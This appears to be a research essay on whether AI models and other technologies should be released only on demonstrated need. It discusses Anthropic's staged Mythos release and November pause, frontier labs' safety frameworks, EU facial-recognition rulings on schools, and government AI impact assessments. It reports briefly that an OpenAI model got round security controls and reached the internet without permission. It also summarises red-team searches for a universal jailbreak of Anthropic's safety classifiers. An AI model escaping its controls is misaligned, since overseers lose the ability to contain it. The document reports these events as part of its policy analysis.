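Anthropic did not restrict its own use in the same way. It deployed the model internally on 24 February, six weeks before it told the public. It first held a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, to make sure the model would not damage the company's internal systems. The review was not about whether staff needed a stronger model. By August Anthropic had another stronger model, which it called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, while the company had no plans to release it externally.

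Anthropic meant to restrict outsiders' access to models of this class only temporarily. In its April announcement, the company said its eventual goal was to let users deploy "Mythos-class models at scale" once safeguards existed. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the announcement and accepted it as a reasonable trade-off. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use. Partners in Project Glasswing got the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, named Mythos 5.

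Anthropic built the safeguards on classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests for signs of misuse. When a classifier flags a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or one that looks like an attempt to copy the model's abilities, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Outsiders spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats the safeguards, and found none. Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

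Anthropic wanted to release Fable 5 "as soon as we could", so it accepted safeguards that were too broad. As a result, most questions about biology and chemistry went to a weaker model. Biologists may have had more to gain from Fable 5 than most customers, but their work looks too much like that of somebody building a weapon. Anthropic promised some of them separate access in the following weeks.

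The launch materials included evidence of benefit. Stripe, a payments company, reported that Fable 5 changed a codebase of 50 million lines in a day, a job that would have taken a team over two months by hand. For a release decision, the fairer comparison is with Opus 4.8, which customers already had. Fable 5 scored higher than Opus 4.8 on benchmarks, but benchmarks do not measure what customers gain. Anthropic's only statement about demand was that it expected it to be very high and hard to predict.

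### What Anthropic paused in November

Some press reports merged several decisions into one. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a six-week delay to a model's release. But the passages Johnson quotes, together with the rest of Amodei's essay, describe four separate measures:

- Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models, and pushed back some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Amodei gave no end date.
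- It limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- It put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January at the earliest, to improve security and alignment. Alignment here means how well a model follows its users' intentions and human values.
- For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment.

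The first of these bears most directly on release and is the best evidence that Anthropic's safeguards can stop a launch. Amodei wrote that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, which suggests that Anthropic does not treat its safety tests as a formality.

The six-week training delay probably slowed the arrival of dangerous AI by much less than six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project put the effect at a median of two to three days, though they think their model understates it slightly, as Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The effect is smaller than the delay because staff keep running experiments with the models they have, and the training run that eventually starts is a better one. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced on the forum LessWrong, Amodei had called six weeks "very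 substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both judgements can be right, since six weeks may matter a great deal for who is ahead while hardly affecting when the technology arrives.

The 14-day wait works differently because it recurs. If a new model makes research 20 per cent faster than its predecessor, 14 days of work with the old model achieve as much as 14 ÷ 1.2, or about 11.7 days, with the new one, so the company loses about 2.3 days. It loses time again with the next model, which also arrives later because of the first wait. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to the wait throughout a rapid takeoff in AI abilities, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026)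 finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. It uses the AI Futures Project's own model, so its result is not an independent check.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he recalls comparing the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had thought Amodei was offering to slow from 90 km/h to 50, and now thinks 85 is closer. A commenter on LessWrong raised another doubt, that Anthropic may have just finished a large training run and would have spent the six weeks refining the result anyway, which outsiders cannot easily tell. Other measures are harder to fake. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving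 more than 100 others. Anthropic has also given outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.

### The argument that gradual release helps society adapt

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, has long defended the opposite default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in February 2023 that a gradual transition would give people, policymakers and institutions time to understand AI, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. The company calls its policy iterative deployment. The argument runs as follows:

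1. AI will keep improving whether or not a developer releases any particular model.
2. People and institutions learn to live with AI mainly by using it.
3. They can absorb several small changes more easily than one large one.
4. Developers can notice and correct the mistakes they make along the way.
5. So developers should release models step by step as they become ready, and not save them up for one big leap.

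The claim that AI improves regardless of release is the weakest, because releases speed up the competition. For example, OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 sent Google into an emergency effort to catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei accepts the same point about his own company, writing that being ahead gives Anthropic more power to raise standards but "also accelerates the field".

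People learn to deal with many of AI's effects by using it. Teachers, for example, could hardly have worked out what to do about chatbot-written essays before their pupils had chatbots. But giving the public a model that finds flaws in a hospital's computers does not make those computers safer. The people who need experience with such a model are those who maintain the software, and Project Glasswing gave them that experience without a general release.

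Releasing a model also does not make the change small. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a "striking leap" over its predecessor, and a public release would have brought that whole change in one day. Even modest changes come too quickly if they arrive every three months and institutions need a year to write a rule.

Whether a developer can correct a mistake depends on how it released the model. Anthropic can shut off the servers that run its models, and in June the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days (Parekh, 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI*). No one can recall a model whose weights, the numbers that make it work, are free to download. Switching off a model also cannot undo an attack already carried out with it.

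These tests leave an argument for widening access in stages and checking for harm between them. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator. It published only a small version in February, citing the risk of misuse, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November after reporting no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates had built and published their own copy. Anthropic followed much the same pattern with Mythos, but widened access by organisation rather than by model size. OpenAI has also departed from its default. It slowed the release of its Astra model in August because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. In September it delayed training its most powerful models after one got round security controls and reached the internet without permission, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz,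 2026).

### The argument from unused capability

OpenAI has also argued that people use too little of what AI can already do. In November 2025 it called the gap between what AI can do and how most people use it "immense". In January 2026 it urged governments to close this gap, which it calls the capability overhang, and reported that its typical power user drew on about seven times as much of its models' reasoning ability as the typical user. The argument is that people would be better off using AI for more of the useful things it can do, and that wider deployment would get them to do so.

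Few people would dispute the first part, given how few businesses have adopted AI. The argument depends on the claim that people would be better off, which is a claim about need. A gap between capability and use is not itself a loss. Paris did not install the ventilator of 1876 along the Seine, and it is not obvious that this was a mistake. The gap in AI must include a good deal of real underuse, but it also includes tasks that a spreadsheet does as well and tasks where checking the AI's answer takes longer than doing the work. Comparing heavy users with light ones cannot distinguish these cases, and would count a Microsoft engineer's use of AI to answer questions already covered in the documentation as progress in closing the gap.

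Wider deployment also does not reliably produce use, as the doctors who had AI scribes and seldom opened them show.

Still, the argument is a serious objection to requiring proof of need before every release. Harmful releases make the news, but underuse goes largely unrecorded, as it did for the patients with TTP who died before plasma exchange reached them. OpenAI could strengthen its case by giving a tool to a random half of a group of people who don't use it, then comparing how the two halves fare.

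### Built and held back

Some capabilities have gone unreleased for years. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had a method of watermarking ChatGPT's text that had been ready for about a year. The method slightly alters the model's choice of words to leave a pattern that a detector can find but readers cannot see. According to company documents, it was 99.9 per cent accurate on long enough passages. Teachers wanted a way to detect AI-written text, and OpenAI's own survey found that people around the world favoured a detection tool by four to one.

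OpenAI's stated reasons for waiting were that users could defeat the watermark by having another model reword the text, and that detection might stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a second language. But the company had also surveyed ChatGPT users, and nearly 30 per cent said they would use ChatGPT less if it added a watermark and a rival did not. The teachers likely to benefit from a watermark were not the customers OpenAI stood to lose. Google faced the same choice and put its own watermark into the text of its Gemini chatbot. It reported in 2024 that a test on about 20 million responses had found no drop in users' ratings.

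OpenAI's voice-cloning tool, Voice Engine, can imitate a speaker from a 15-second recording. The company announced it in March 2024 but gave access only to a small group of partners, because people could use it for impersonation in an election year. It also urged banks to stop using voices to identify customers. A year later OpenAI had still not released the tool widely, even though other companies, such as ElevenLabs, were already selling voice cloning.

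A competitor's release apparently led Google to open its chatbot to the public. The company showed its conversational model LaMDA in May 2021 but allowed the public only limited demonstrations. Executives worried about false or offensive answers under Google's name, and the engineers who had pressed for a release left to start their own company. Eighteen months after the LaMDA announcement, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public 111 days later. Bard still made things up, including an error in Google's own advertisement for it. The technology had not become much safer in those 111 days, so Google more plausibly released Bard because the disadvantages of waiting had grown. Google may also have delayed a release because a chatbot that answers questions directly threatens the advertising around search results.

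### Clauses about rivals

Google had no written rule on what to do if a competitor moved first, but developers have since written such rules. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

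Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy bound the company to halt scaling or deployment if its safeguards were not ready for a dangerous capability, according to PC Gamer. Version 3, adopted in early 2026, dropped this commitment. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, quoting Axios, reports that Anthropic will still hold back dangerous AI, but only until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version has no gate that a model must pass before release and no longer commits the company to keeping itself able to pause.

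The reasoning behind such clauses is that if attackers can already get a dangerous model elsewhere, withholding a similar one protects few people and lets a less careful company take the lead. This is sound for a single decision but works badly as a rule for a whole industry. Suppose three developers each promise to keep their safeguards for as long as the other two do. If one breaks the promise, the other two are free to drop their safeguards as well, so in practice the least careful developer sets the standard for all three.

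Anthropic's clause is also weak because it binds only a company with a significant lead. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months is not a significant lead, the commitment will seldom apply.

So far Anthropic has been more cautious than the clause requires. Early in October it said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). A rival's progress had come close to excusing weaker safeguards, but in November Anthropic disclosed a pause to strengthen them. The policy group ARI praised Anthropic's earlier restraint over Mythos but warned that one company's voluntary choice is not a system of governance, and a company can later abandon its caution.

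Developers know that they are in the same position as the two hospitals that each bought ultrasound machines because the other might. On the day of Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits that developers would commit not to cross until they understood their models better, according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). Under a clause about rivals, one company's lapse releases the others from their commitments. Under a common limit, each company would instead hold back on condition that the others did, although somebody would have to check that they all complied.

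### Frameworks that ask about risk

Release frameworks focus on how dangerous a model is. Anthropic opened its first Risk Report under version 3 by stating that the report evaluates how far the company's systems pose catastrophic risk. Anthropic's list of voluntary commitments also gives identifying potential risks as the purpose of testing before release. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework sets critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection, and requires a review of the safety case before external launch. None of these documents requires a company to show that anyone needs a model before releasing it.

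In its framework, OpenAI decides which dangers to track by asking whether a harm is "net new", meaning that people could not have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of 2021. This is a strict comparator, but OpenAI applies it only to harm. A need test would also require asking what the new model lets people do that they could not do with the old one.

Developers can fairly argue that NICE could assess chest X-ray software because it knew who the patients were and what the software had to improve, whereas a general-purpose model has no such defined scope. Customers can try a model and stop paying if it does not help, which is a partial test. But customers weigh only the benefits and harms to themselves. A water company attacked by criminals with a model's help would have had no say in whether the model was worth releasing.

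Considering only risk can also lead to decisions that are too strict. If two models could help a criminal equally, a fixed risk limit would block both, even if one might speed up drug research and the other only writes slightly better emails. Fable 5's safeguards restricted biologists in a similar way. Drug regulators accept more serious side effects from a cancer treatment than from a headache pill because they also consider the benefits.

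### Capability, rivalry and revenue

Capability alone was almost enough for developers to deploy a model internally. After one day of review, Anthropic gave its staff a model that it would not sell. Public release required more than capability, since the watermark and Voice Engine both worked but neither reached the public for years, if at all.

The best evidence that rivalry drives releases is Google's sudden release of Bard after ChatGPT. But ChatGPT both gave Google a competitor and, by attracting an estimated 100 million users in two months, showed how many people wanted a chatbot. Voice Engine helps to separate these two effects, because OpenAI waited to release it even though rivals were selling voice cloning. However, voice cloning was a small market compared with ChatGPT's. Rivalry may work mainly by threatening revenue, so a company may ignore a competitor in a business that hardly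 matters to it.

Fable 5 is a harder case. Amodei said in October that holding Mythos back until June had probably used up a significant part of a lead of several months. Anthropic therefore seems to have released the model while it was still ahead, not in response to a rival's product. Revenue is one explanation, as the company was preparing for a possible stock market listing, according to TechCentral.ie. Anthropic's own explanation was that its safeguards were ready and it had always meant to release models of this kind. It may also have feared that a rival would catch up.

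A revenue motive fits more of these decisions than rivalry does, including the decision not to watermark. It does not seem to fit the November pause, since Anthropic gave up sales, but the company may have lost less than it appears. In June it lacked the computing capacity to keep Fable 5 in its ordinary subscriptions, and a company that cannot serve all its customers loses less by delaying a new product. Its shares also rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is only weak evidence that investors did not expect the pause to cost the company much.

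The end of the pause may be more informative than the start. If Anthropic published in advance the standard its classifiers have to meet, outsiders could see whether it resumed general release because the classifiers had met that standard or because a competitor had launched something better.

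## Facial recognition at school gates: the legal test of necessity

AI developers can release a model without showing that anyone needs it, but European law requires something closer to proof of need from organisations that want to identify people by their faces. In 2019 the data protection authorities of Sweden and France each examined a plan to use facial recognition in schools, and both concluded that the schools could manage without it.

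The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the European Union since 2018 to organisations that handle information about identifiable people. Facial recognition software measures a face in an image and compares the measurements with those of stored faces. The GDPR classes these measurements as biometric data, which organisations may not use to identify people unless one of a short list of exceptions applies.

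### Twenty-two pupils in Skellefteå

Swedish upper secondary schools must normally tell parents the same day when a pupil misses lessons without good reason, so teachers have to keep accurate registers. *Tillsyn enligt EU:s dataskyddsförordning 2016/679* (2019), a decision by Sweden's data protection authority, Datainspektionen, describes how a school in the municipality of Skellefteå tried to automate attendance registration. For three weeks, a camera filmed 22 pupils entering a classroom, and software matched their faces to pictures taken beforehand. The school kept the data on an offline computer in a locked cupboard. Parents gave explicit consent, and teachers could still register pupils who preferred not to take part.

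The municipality's school board said that roll call took 10 minutes per lesson and that facial recognition would save the school 17,280 hours a year, roughly the working time of ten full-time staff. That would require more than 100,000 lessons a year. Ten minutes for a class of 22 is about 27 seconds per name. A teacher ticking names on a tablet would probably be quicker, so facial recognition would save less time compared with that method.

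The board also had better arguments. Checks had shown that the manual registers contained errors, and the board said that facial recognition had worked best of the methods it tried. Forrester's *A Lesson On Facial Recognition, Privacy, And GDPR From The Far North* reports that the supplier, Tieto, also tested radio tags, but many pupils forgot to bring theirs to class.

Datainspektionen fined the board 200,000 kronor (about €20,000), out of a maximum of 10 million. It did not accept the parents' consent as valid, because pupils depend on the school for their grades and future prospects, so a family cannot freely refuse. It accepted that the school had a legal duty to record attendance, but no law authorised using biometric data to do it. Because the school could take attendance in ways that intruded less on pupils, Datainspektionen found the camera disproportionate, even though it was used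 on few pupils for a short time.

Datainspektionen discussed the alternatives in only one sentence. It did not address the errors in the manual registers or explain why a register with some mistakes was good enough. It listed the 17,280 hours among the facts but did not use them in its reasoning. It even counted the board's wish to work more efficiently against the board, as a sign that the board had acted deliberately. An appeal court in Stockholm upheld the fine in 2021, again because the consent was not voluntary, according to MLex's *Facial recognition usage by Swedish school* (2021).

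### Virtual gates in Nice and Marseille

The French plan came from the regional government of Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur. In July 2016 the region approved a partnership with the American technology company Cisco, as part of its ambition to become Europe's first "smart region". In 2017 it invited two schools, one in Nice and one in Marseille, to try facial recognition at the entrance. This account comes from *Requête* (2019), a court filing by La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group that opposed the plan together with a human rights league, a parents' federation and a teachers' union.

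The sequence looks like technology push, but the region was also worried about terrorism. It had adopted a school security plan before the Cisco agreement, and by 2017 it had spent more than €20 million on measures that included 1,300 cameras and 128 mediators outside schools.

The system would have checked the faces of consenting pupils at a "virtual gate" and tracked visitors' movements through the building. Mélenchon, an opposition member of parliament, wrote in a question to the government, *Caméras biométriques dans des lycées de la région PACA*, that about 100 of 1,000 pupils had volunteered. The region said it wanted to help gate staff, shorten queues and stop impostors. It also told the French data protection authority, CNIL, that schools faced growing security demands while successive cuts reduced their staff.

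The regional council voted for the trial in December 2018, before the assessment of its privacy impact was finished. Christian Estrosi, the mayor of Nice, told the council that once the trial had proved itself, the region would extend the system very quickly, because it would only need to add software to the schools' existing cameras. Hospitals that already owned a cell separator or a scanner were in a similar position.

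CNIL objected in October 2019, before any pupil had used the gates. AFP's *La Cnil s'oppose à la reconnaissance faciale à l'entrée des lycées* (2019) quotes CNIL's finding that the system was "neither necessary nor proportionate", because a less intrusive check, such as a badge, was available. Estrosi replied that CNIL seemed stuck in the twentieth century. INA's *La CNIL refuse l'installation de caméras à comparaison faciale dans des lycées* (2022) records that teachers' and pupils' unions wanted the money spent on adults at the gates.

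In February 2020 an administrative court annulled the decision to launch the trial, partly because head teachers, not the region, are responsible for supervising pupils (Tribunal administratif de Marseille, *La Quadrature du Net et autres*, 2020). The court also held that a signed form did not guarantee free consent from people under the school's authority. On need, it found that the region had not shown, or even argued, that badges, with video surveillance if necessary, would be inadequate.

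The region had told CNIL in 2017 that only facial comparison could provide a quick and reliable check. It did not make that case in court, so the judgment is stronger evidence about who has to prove need than about how well badges work.

Relying on consent also weakened the claim of need. If guards could safely admit the roughly 900 pupils who had not volunteered, it is hard to see why the school needed cameras for the other 100. The region could answer that it wanted to learn whether the gates would be faster for everyone, but that would support the claimants' argument that the trial's real purpose was to evaluate the technology.

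### Necessity and proportionality, step by step

Lawyers commonly divide the proportionality test into four steps. The arguments in the Swedish and French decisions fit these steps well, although neither decision is organized around them.

1. The organisation must have a legitimate and specific purpose. Recording attendance and keeping intruders out both qualify. An interest in the technology itself is a poor substitute. When a French school asked in 2011 to scan the veins in pupils' fingers at the canteen door, it mentioned its interest in principle in using new technologies, and CNIL refused.

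2. The measure must serve that purpose. Accuracy matters here, and the Skellefteå board's own documents noted that a hat or headscarf could make the software fail.

3. No less intrusive means must be able to achieve the purpose adequately. Under the GDPR, an organisation should process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve its purpose by other means. Both school plans failed at this step.

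4. The benefit must justify the intrusion that remains. A system can be the only one that works and still fail here, for instance if it records children all day to prevent a trivial nuisance. CNIL has long been stricter about children, partly because it fears that biometric checks will accustom them to surveillance.

The third step differs most from a test of whether a product works. Suppose that badges correctly record 97 per cent of pupils and facial recognition records 99 per cent, at the same price. A buyer comparing performance or cost-effectiveness would choose facial recognition. Under the legal test, the school must use badges if 97 per cent is good enough for its purpose, because the less intrusive option only has to be adequate. A low price or a large saving of time does not justify an unnecessary intrusion.

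The law sets no number for what is good enough, so somebody still has to decide. A register that misses 3 per cent of pupils may be fine for ordinary lessons but not for finding out who is inside a burning building. CNIL did explain its standard in a 2008 case about fingerprint checks at another French school. It found that a card would give enough security for what was at stake, because the school was not protecting a sensitive area used by a few people.

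The law also leaves less room for experiments than health assessors do. NICE could allow chest X-ray software in research despite weak evidence. Datainspektionen held that the GDPR has no exemption for pilots, and CNIL's *Facial recognition* (2019) applies the same requirements to experimental uses. Computer Weekly's *Sweden's first GDPR fine sets regulatory tone* (2019) reports a fear that such rulings could make organisations too cautious about digital technology.

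This fear has some basis, because a school may need to trial facial recognition to show that the alternatives fail, but cannot run the trial until it has shown this. The school can reduce this problem by testing the alternatives first. It can try badges or tablet registers for a term without putting anyone's face in a database, and if they work, facial recognition is not necessary.

### Where the test gives way

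Data protection law applies only to uses that involve personal data. A hospital doesn't infringe anyone's privacy by buying a surgical robot its patients don't need, nor does an engineer by having an AI agent write throwaway code.

Where the necessity test applies, its result depends heavily on how the organisation describes its purpose. A paper register is enough if the purpose is to know who is in class, but if the purpose is to know this without using any of the teacher's time, the register fails by definition and the camera begins to look necessary. The French region's argument about staff cuts worked the same way. Treating the cuts as fixed rules out another adult at the gate, although the government that cut the posts could restore them.

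CNIL has accepted facial recognition elsewhere, including at airport borders, where officers have to establish exactly who each traveller is. It required organisations to show, case by case, that they need such reliable identification. Biometric Update's *French regulator clarifies facial recognition position* reports that CNIL also cited a voluntary trial at the Nice Carnival as acceptable, though according to INA, CNIL was sceptical about the trial's results.

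In July 2025 CNIL found that cameras estimating the age of tobacconists' customers were neither necessary nor proportionate, even though the cameras do not identify anyone (ActuIA, *The CNIL opposes the use of smart cameras to estimate customers' age*).

Surveillance can also pass the necessity test in part. In 2023 the Swedish authority, by then called IMY, reviewed a Stockholm school where about 50 ordinary cameras recorded around the clock. The EDPB's *Camera surveillance during daytime is justified at Swedish school to prevent fires* (2023) reports that IMY accepted filming in certain areas because of the danger to life from fires. IMY found the rest more intrusive than necessary and fined the city's education board 800,000 kronor, four times the Skellefteå fine.

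### How the EU AI Act uses necessity

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies a test of necessity mainly to the police. Since February 2025 it has prohibited them from using live facial recognition in public places unless it is strictly necessary to find missing people or victims of crimes such as kidnapping, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in serious crimes. A country that wants to use these exceptions must pass its own law.

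Swedish police may use real-time facial recognition "if absolutely necessary" under a law in force since 1 July 2026, according to the Riksdag's *Police may use AI for real-time facial recognition*. They need a permit from a prosecutor or court, but in urgent cases they can start without one and apply within 24 hours.

The Swedish law is consistent with the school decision, because finding a kidnapped child matters much more than taking a register, and a badge would not help find the child. But the law also covers people reasonably suspected of crimes that can carry four years in prison, a wider group than the kidnapping example suggests. CNIL warned in 2019 that uses could gradually accumulate and change society without anyone having openly chosen the result, and a test applied to one use at a time is poorly suited to preventing that.

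The AI Act bans systems that infer pupils' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, but it does not ban using facial recognition to take attendance. It classes systems that identify people from a distance as high-risk, so their makers must manage risks, test accuracy and allow for human oversight, but they do not have to show that a school needs the product.

Software that only confirms a claimed identity falls outside this high-risk category. The French region argued that its gates only compared faces and did not recognise them. That distinction did not change CNIL's conclusion, but it could matter under the Act. The GDPR therefore remains the main obstacle for a European school.

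### Schools in 2025 and 2026

Facial recognition in schools has continued to spread outside the EU, under different rules on consent and need. Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, and a 2012 act lets English and Welsh schools use pupils' biometric data if a parent consents in writing and the pupil does not object. Current government guidance, *Protection of biometric data of children in schools and colleges*, takes account of data legislation passed in 2025. Swedish and French judges would not accept such consent for attendance or entry checks. British schools must still assess the risks before using the technology, and Hasan's *Facial recognition in schools* describes a reprimand for a school that did not.

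Russia has a plan for biometric security in schools, but Meduza's *Russia's biometric school security plan promises safety but risks students' personal data* reports that schools may still choose their own entry checks. National standards that took effect in January 2025 do not explicitly mention biometrics.

Some legislators want to ban the technology instead of assessing each use. *Proposition de loi visant à l'interdiction de la reconnaissance faciale* (Martin, Panot and colleagues, 2025), a bill put before the French National Assembly, would ban facial recognition. In the United States, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly would bar school districts from using biometric systems on pupils. With a ban, school boards would not have to judge whether a use is necessary, but they would also lose any use that could pass the test.

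The largest deployment is in India. News Minimalist's *AI facial recognition to track student attendance statewide*, summarising a report in The Hindu, says that one state decided to use facial recognition for attendance in all its government and aided schools from the 2025–26 school year. Officials had found that the number of pupils registered differed from the number present.

This is a stronger claim of need than Skellefteå's, because a teacher's roll call is not an adequate alternative if officials doubt the teacher's records. Under the European test, the state would still have to explain why unannounced headcounts by inspectors could not catch the same errors.

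## How a need-based review of AI could be designed

Under European law, a school that wants to scan pupils' faces must show that a badge or a register would not be enough. Few organisations that adopt AI face a test this strict, but some public bodies already require staff to explain why they want an automated system before launching it. In Canada and the Netherlands, a poor explanation does not by itself stop the launch.

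### Reviews that already ask about need

Canadian federal departments must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they use an automated system to make or support official decisions about people, such as who gets a visa. At first, departments did not have to justify using automation. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, three members of the government's policy team, objected to this in a consultation paper, *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*. They wrote that public bodies had not always had "a clear and demonstrable need" for AI, and that its popularity as an innovative solution had made it attractive. Around 80 per cent of federal institutions were exploring AI in 2019–20.

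Canadian government departments now have to answer questions about need. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes the question "What are the client needs the system will address?" Staff must also describe how they identified those needs, how well the service performs against its targets, and how the system would change that performance. They must state whether they considered a process without automation.

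The multiple-choice answers are weaker than the questions. A department can rate its system as slightly, moderately or very effective at meeting the need, but not as ineffective. When asked what would happen if it didn't deploy the system, it can choose from five bad outcomes or write in another, but none of the listed options is that little would change. It can also give "use innovative approaches" as a reason for automating.

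The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* converts the answers into a risk score of up to 169 points, which places the system at one of four impact levels. The group of questions that includes the reasons for automation carries 22 of those points. A project with 90 points scores 53 per cent, which is Level III. If its safeguards earn at least 80 per cent of their own maximum, the Secretariat deducts 15 per cent from the risk score, which falls to 76.5 points, or 45 per cent, and the project moves to Level II. When staff do not know an answer, they must select the option with the lowest score, which makes the project look less risky.

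The levels determine safeguards, and no level means that the department should not build the system. The senior official who runs the programme is responsible for the assessment, so the person judging the need is usually the person who wants the system. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, systems at Levels I and II need no special approval. The department's top civil servant approves Level III, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, approves Level IV. Bitar and colleagues explain that need became a matter for reflection rather than a requirement because general criteria would be hard to define and apply consistently.

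Bitar and colleagues found five published assessments and noted that the Secretariat had not disciplined anyone under the directive. World Privacy Forum (2024) mentions one by the Department of Veterans Affairs, for a system that supports decisions on disability benefits. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *CIMM* (2023) reports that the department had published seven by December 2023 and that at least four of its systems were at Level II. These counts cannot show whether the assessment questions changed any decision, because a department that drops a project early has no final assessment to publish.

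The questions also apply to only a small part of federal AI. Canada's first register of government AI, released in November 2025, lists 409 systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that departments use 86 per cent of them internally, for efficiency. Most of these probably make no official decision about anyone, so their owners do not have to answer the questions about need. The register has fields for a system's capabilities, data sources and results, but the paper's list of fields does not include the problem the system was meant to solve.

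The Dutch government uses the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), which Utrecht University developed in 2021. A mixed team of lawyers, technical staff and managers discusses why the organisation wants an algorithm and weighs its expected benefits against its effects on fundamental rights. The team can conclude that the organisation should not deploy it. But Straatman, Muis and colleagues (2024), who report on 15 pilots in *FRAIA in action*, write that FRAIA "must not be used as a review tool", fearing that people would then just tick boxes.

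Too few municipalities volunteered for the pilots, so the organisers invited other public bodies and still struggled to fill the places. Initially sceptical participants were impressed by the discussion, though some found it slow. Organisations did not always know when an answer was good enough. The pilots collected opinions about the process, which are weak evidence on whether it stops poor projects. The Dutch cabinet has since said that all new high-risk government AI must go through a human rights assessment.

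On paper, American federal agencies work under stricter rules. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies are run, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025, replacing one from 2024. Before an agency deploys "high-impact" AI, which can significantly affect people's rights or safety, it must assess the system's intended purpose and expected benefit. It must stop using a system that does not meet the memorandum's minimum practices, unless a senior official grants a waiver. Most of those practices concern risk, so an agency could probably comply while using a tool with only a small benefit. Agencies had a year to apply them, which leaves little time for evidence of results.

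Stanford Health Care, a Californian hospital system, has the review closest to a test of benefit. Before the hospital installs a tool, its data scientists assess it with a process called FURM, for fair, useful and reliable models. They simulate how many patients the tool would flag, how many of those the staff could act on and what the patients would gain. They also estimate whether the hospital could afford to keep the tool running. Alison Callahan and colleagues at Stanford reported in 2024 that two of the first six tools they assessed had moved on to planning and implementation. That does not show that the review stopped the other four, but the hospital had the estimates before committing to any of the tools.

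### What starts a review, and who states the problem

A certificate-of-need review usually starts when a provider wants to spend money. That is a poor trigger for AI because a new use may need no new purchase. Hospitals began plasma exchange on machines they already had, and the French region planned to run facial recognition on its existing cameras. A company can give an AI office assistant it already pays for a new task in an afternoon. A review of AI should therefore start when an organization proposes a new use, with a second check when spending or the number of people affected passes a set level. The second check matters because an approved tool can become expensive through use alone, as Uber's budget shows.

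The timing of a review also matters. The Scottish Government's literature review *Impact assessment in governments* reports that officials in several European countries tended to start assessing new regulations late, and that Dutch officials had little room left to consider alternatives. Canada sensibly requires its questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch.

A short screening form would keep trivial cases out of a need review. Some Dutch organisations could not tell whether their technology counted as an algorithm or affected anyone's rights, and Straatman and colleagues recommend a quick scan to settle those questions first. The form could record who is affected, whether they can refuse, what the system costs and how easily the organisation could reverse its decision.

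The people who have the problem should be the ones to state it. This happened with AI scribes, since doctors had complained about paperwork for years before the product existed, but it happens less often than it should. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* (Goerss, Byskov et al., 2026) draws on interviews with 55 people in and around hospitals in four European countries. Some hospitals pursued AI to signal that they were modern. Others considered doctors' time too scarce for early planning, then received tools that doctors found impractical. One company director complained that invitations to doctors usually brought a head physician or a researcher, when he also wanted to hear from emergency room staff.

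Whoever starts a project influences its purpose. In these interviews, projects started by clinicians tended to focus on medical quality and safety, while those started by managers put more weight on efficiency. Software developers may start from neither concern. *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2022) describes a process at Microsoft in which requirements depended on how feasible a feature was and whether a suitable model existed. That is a reasonable way to decide what to build, but it can't establish that anyone needs the result.

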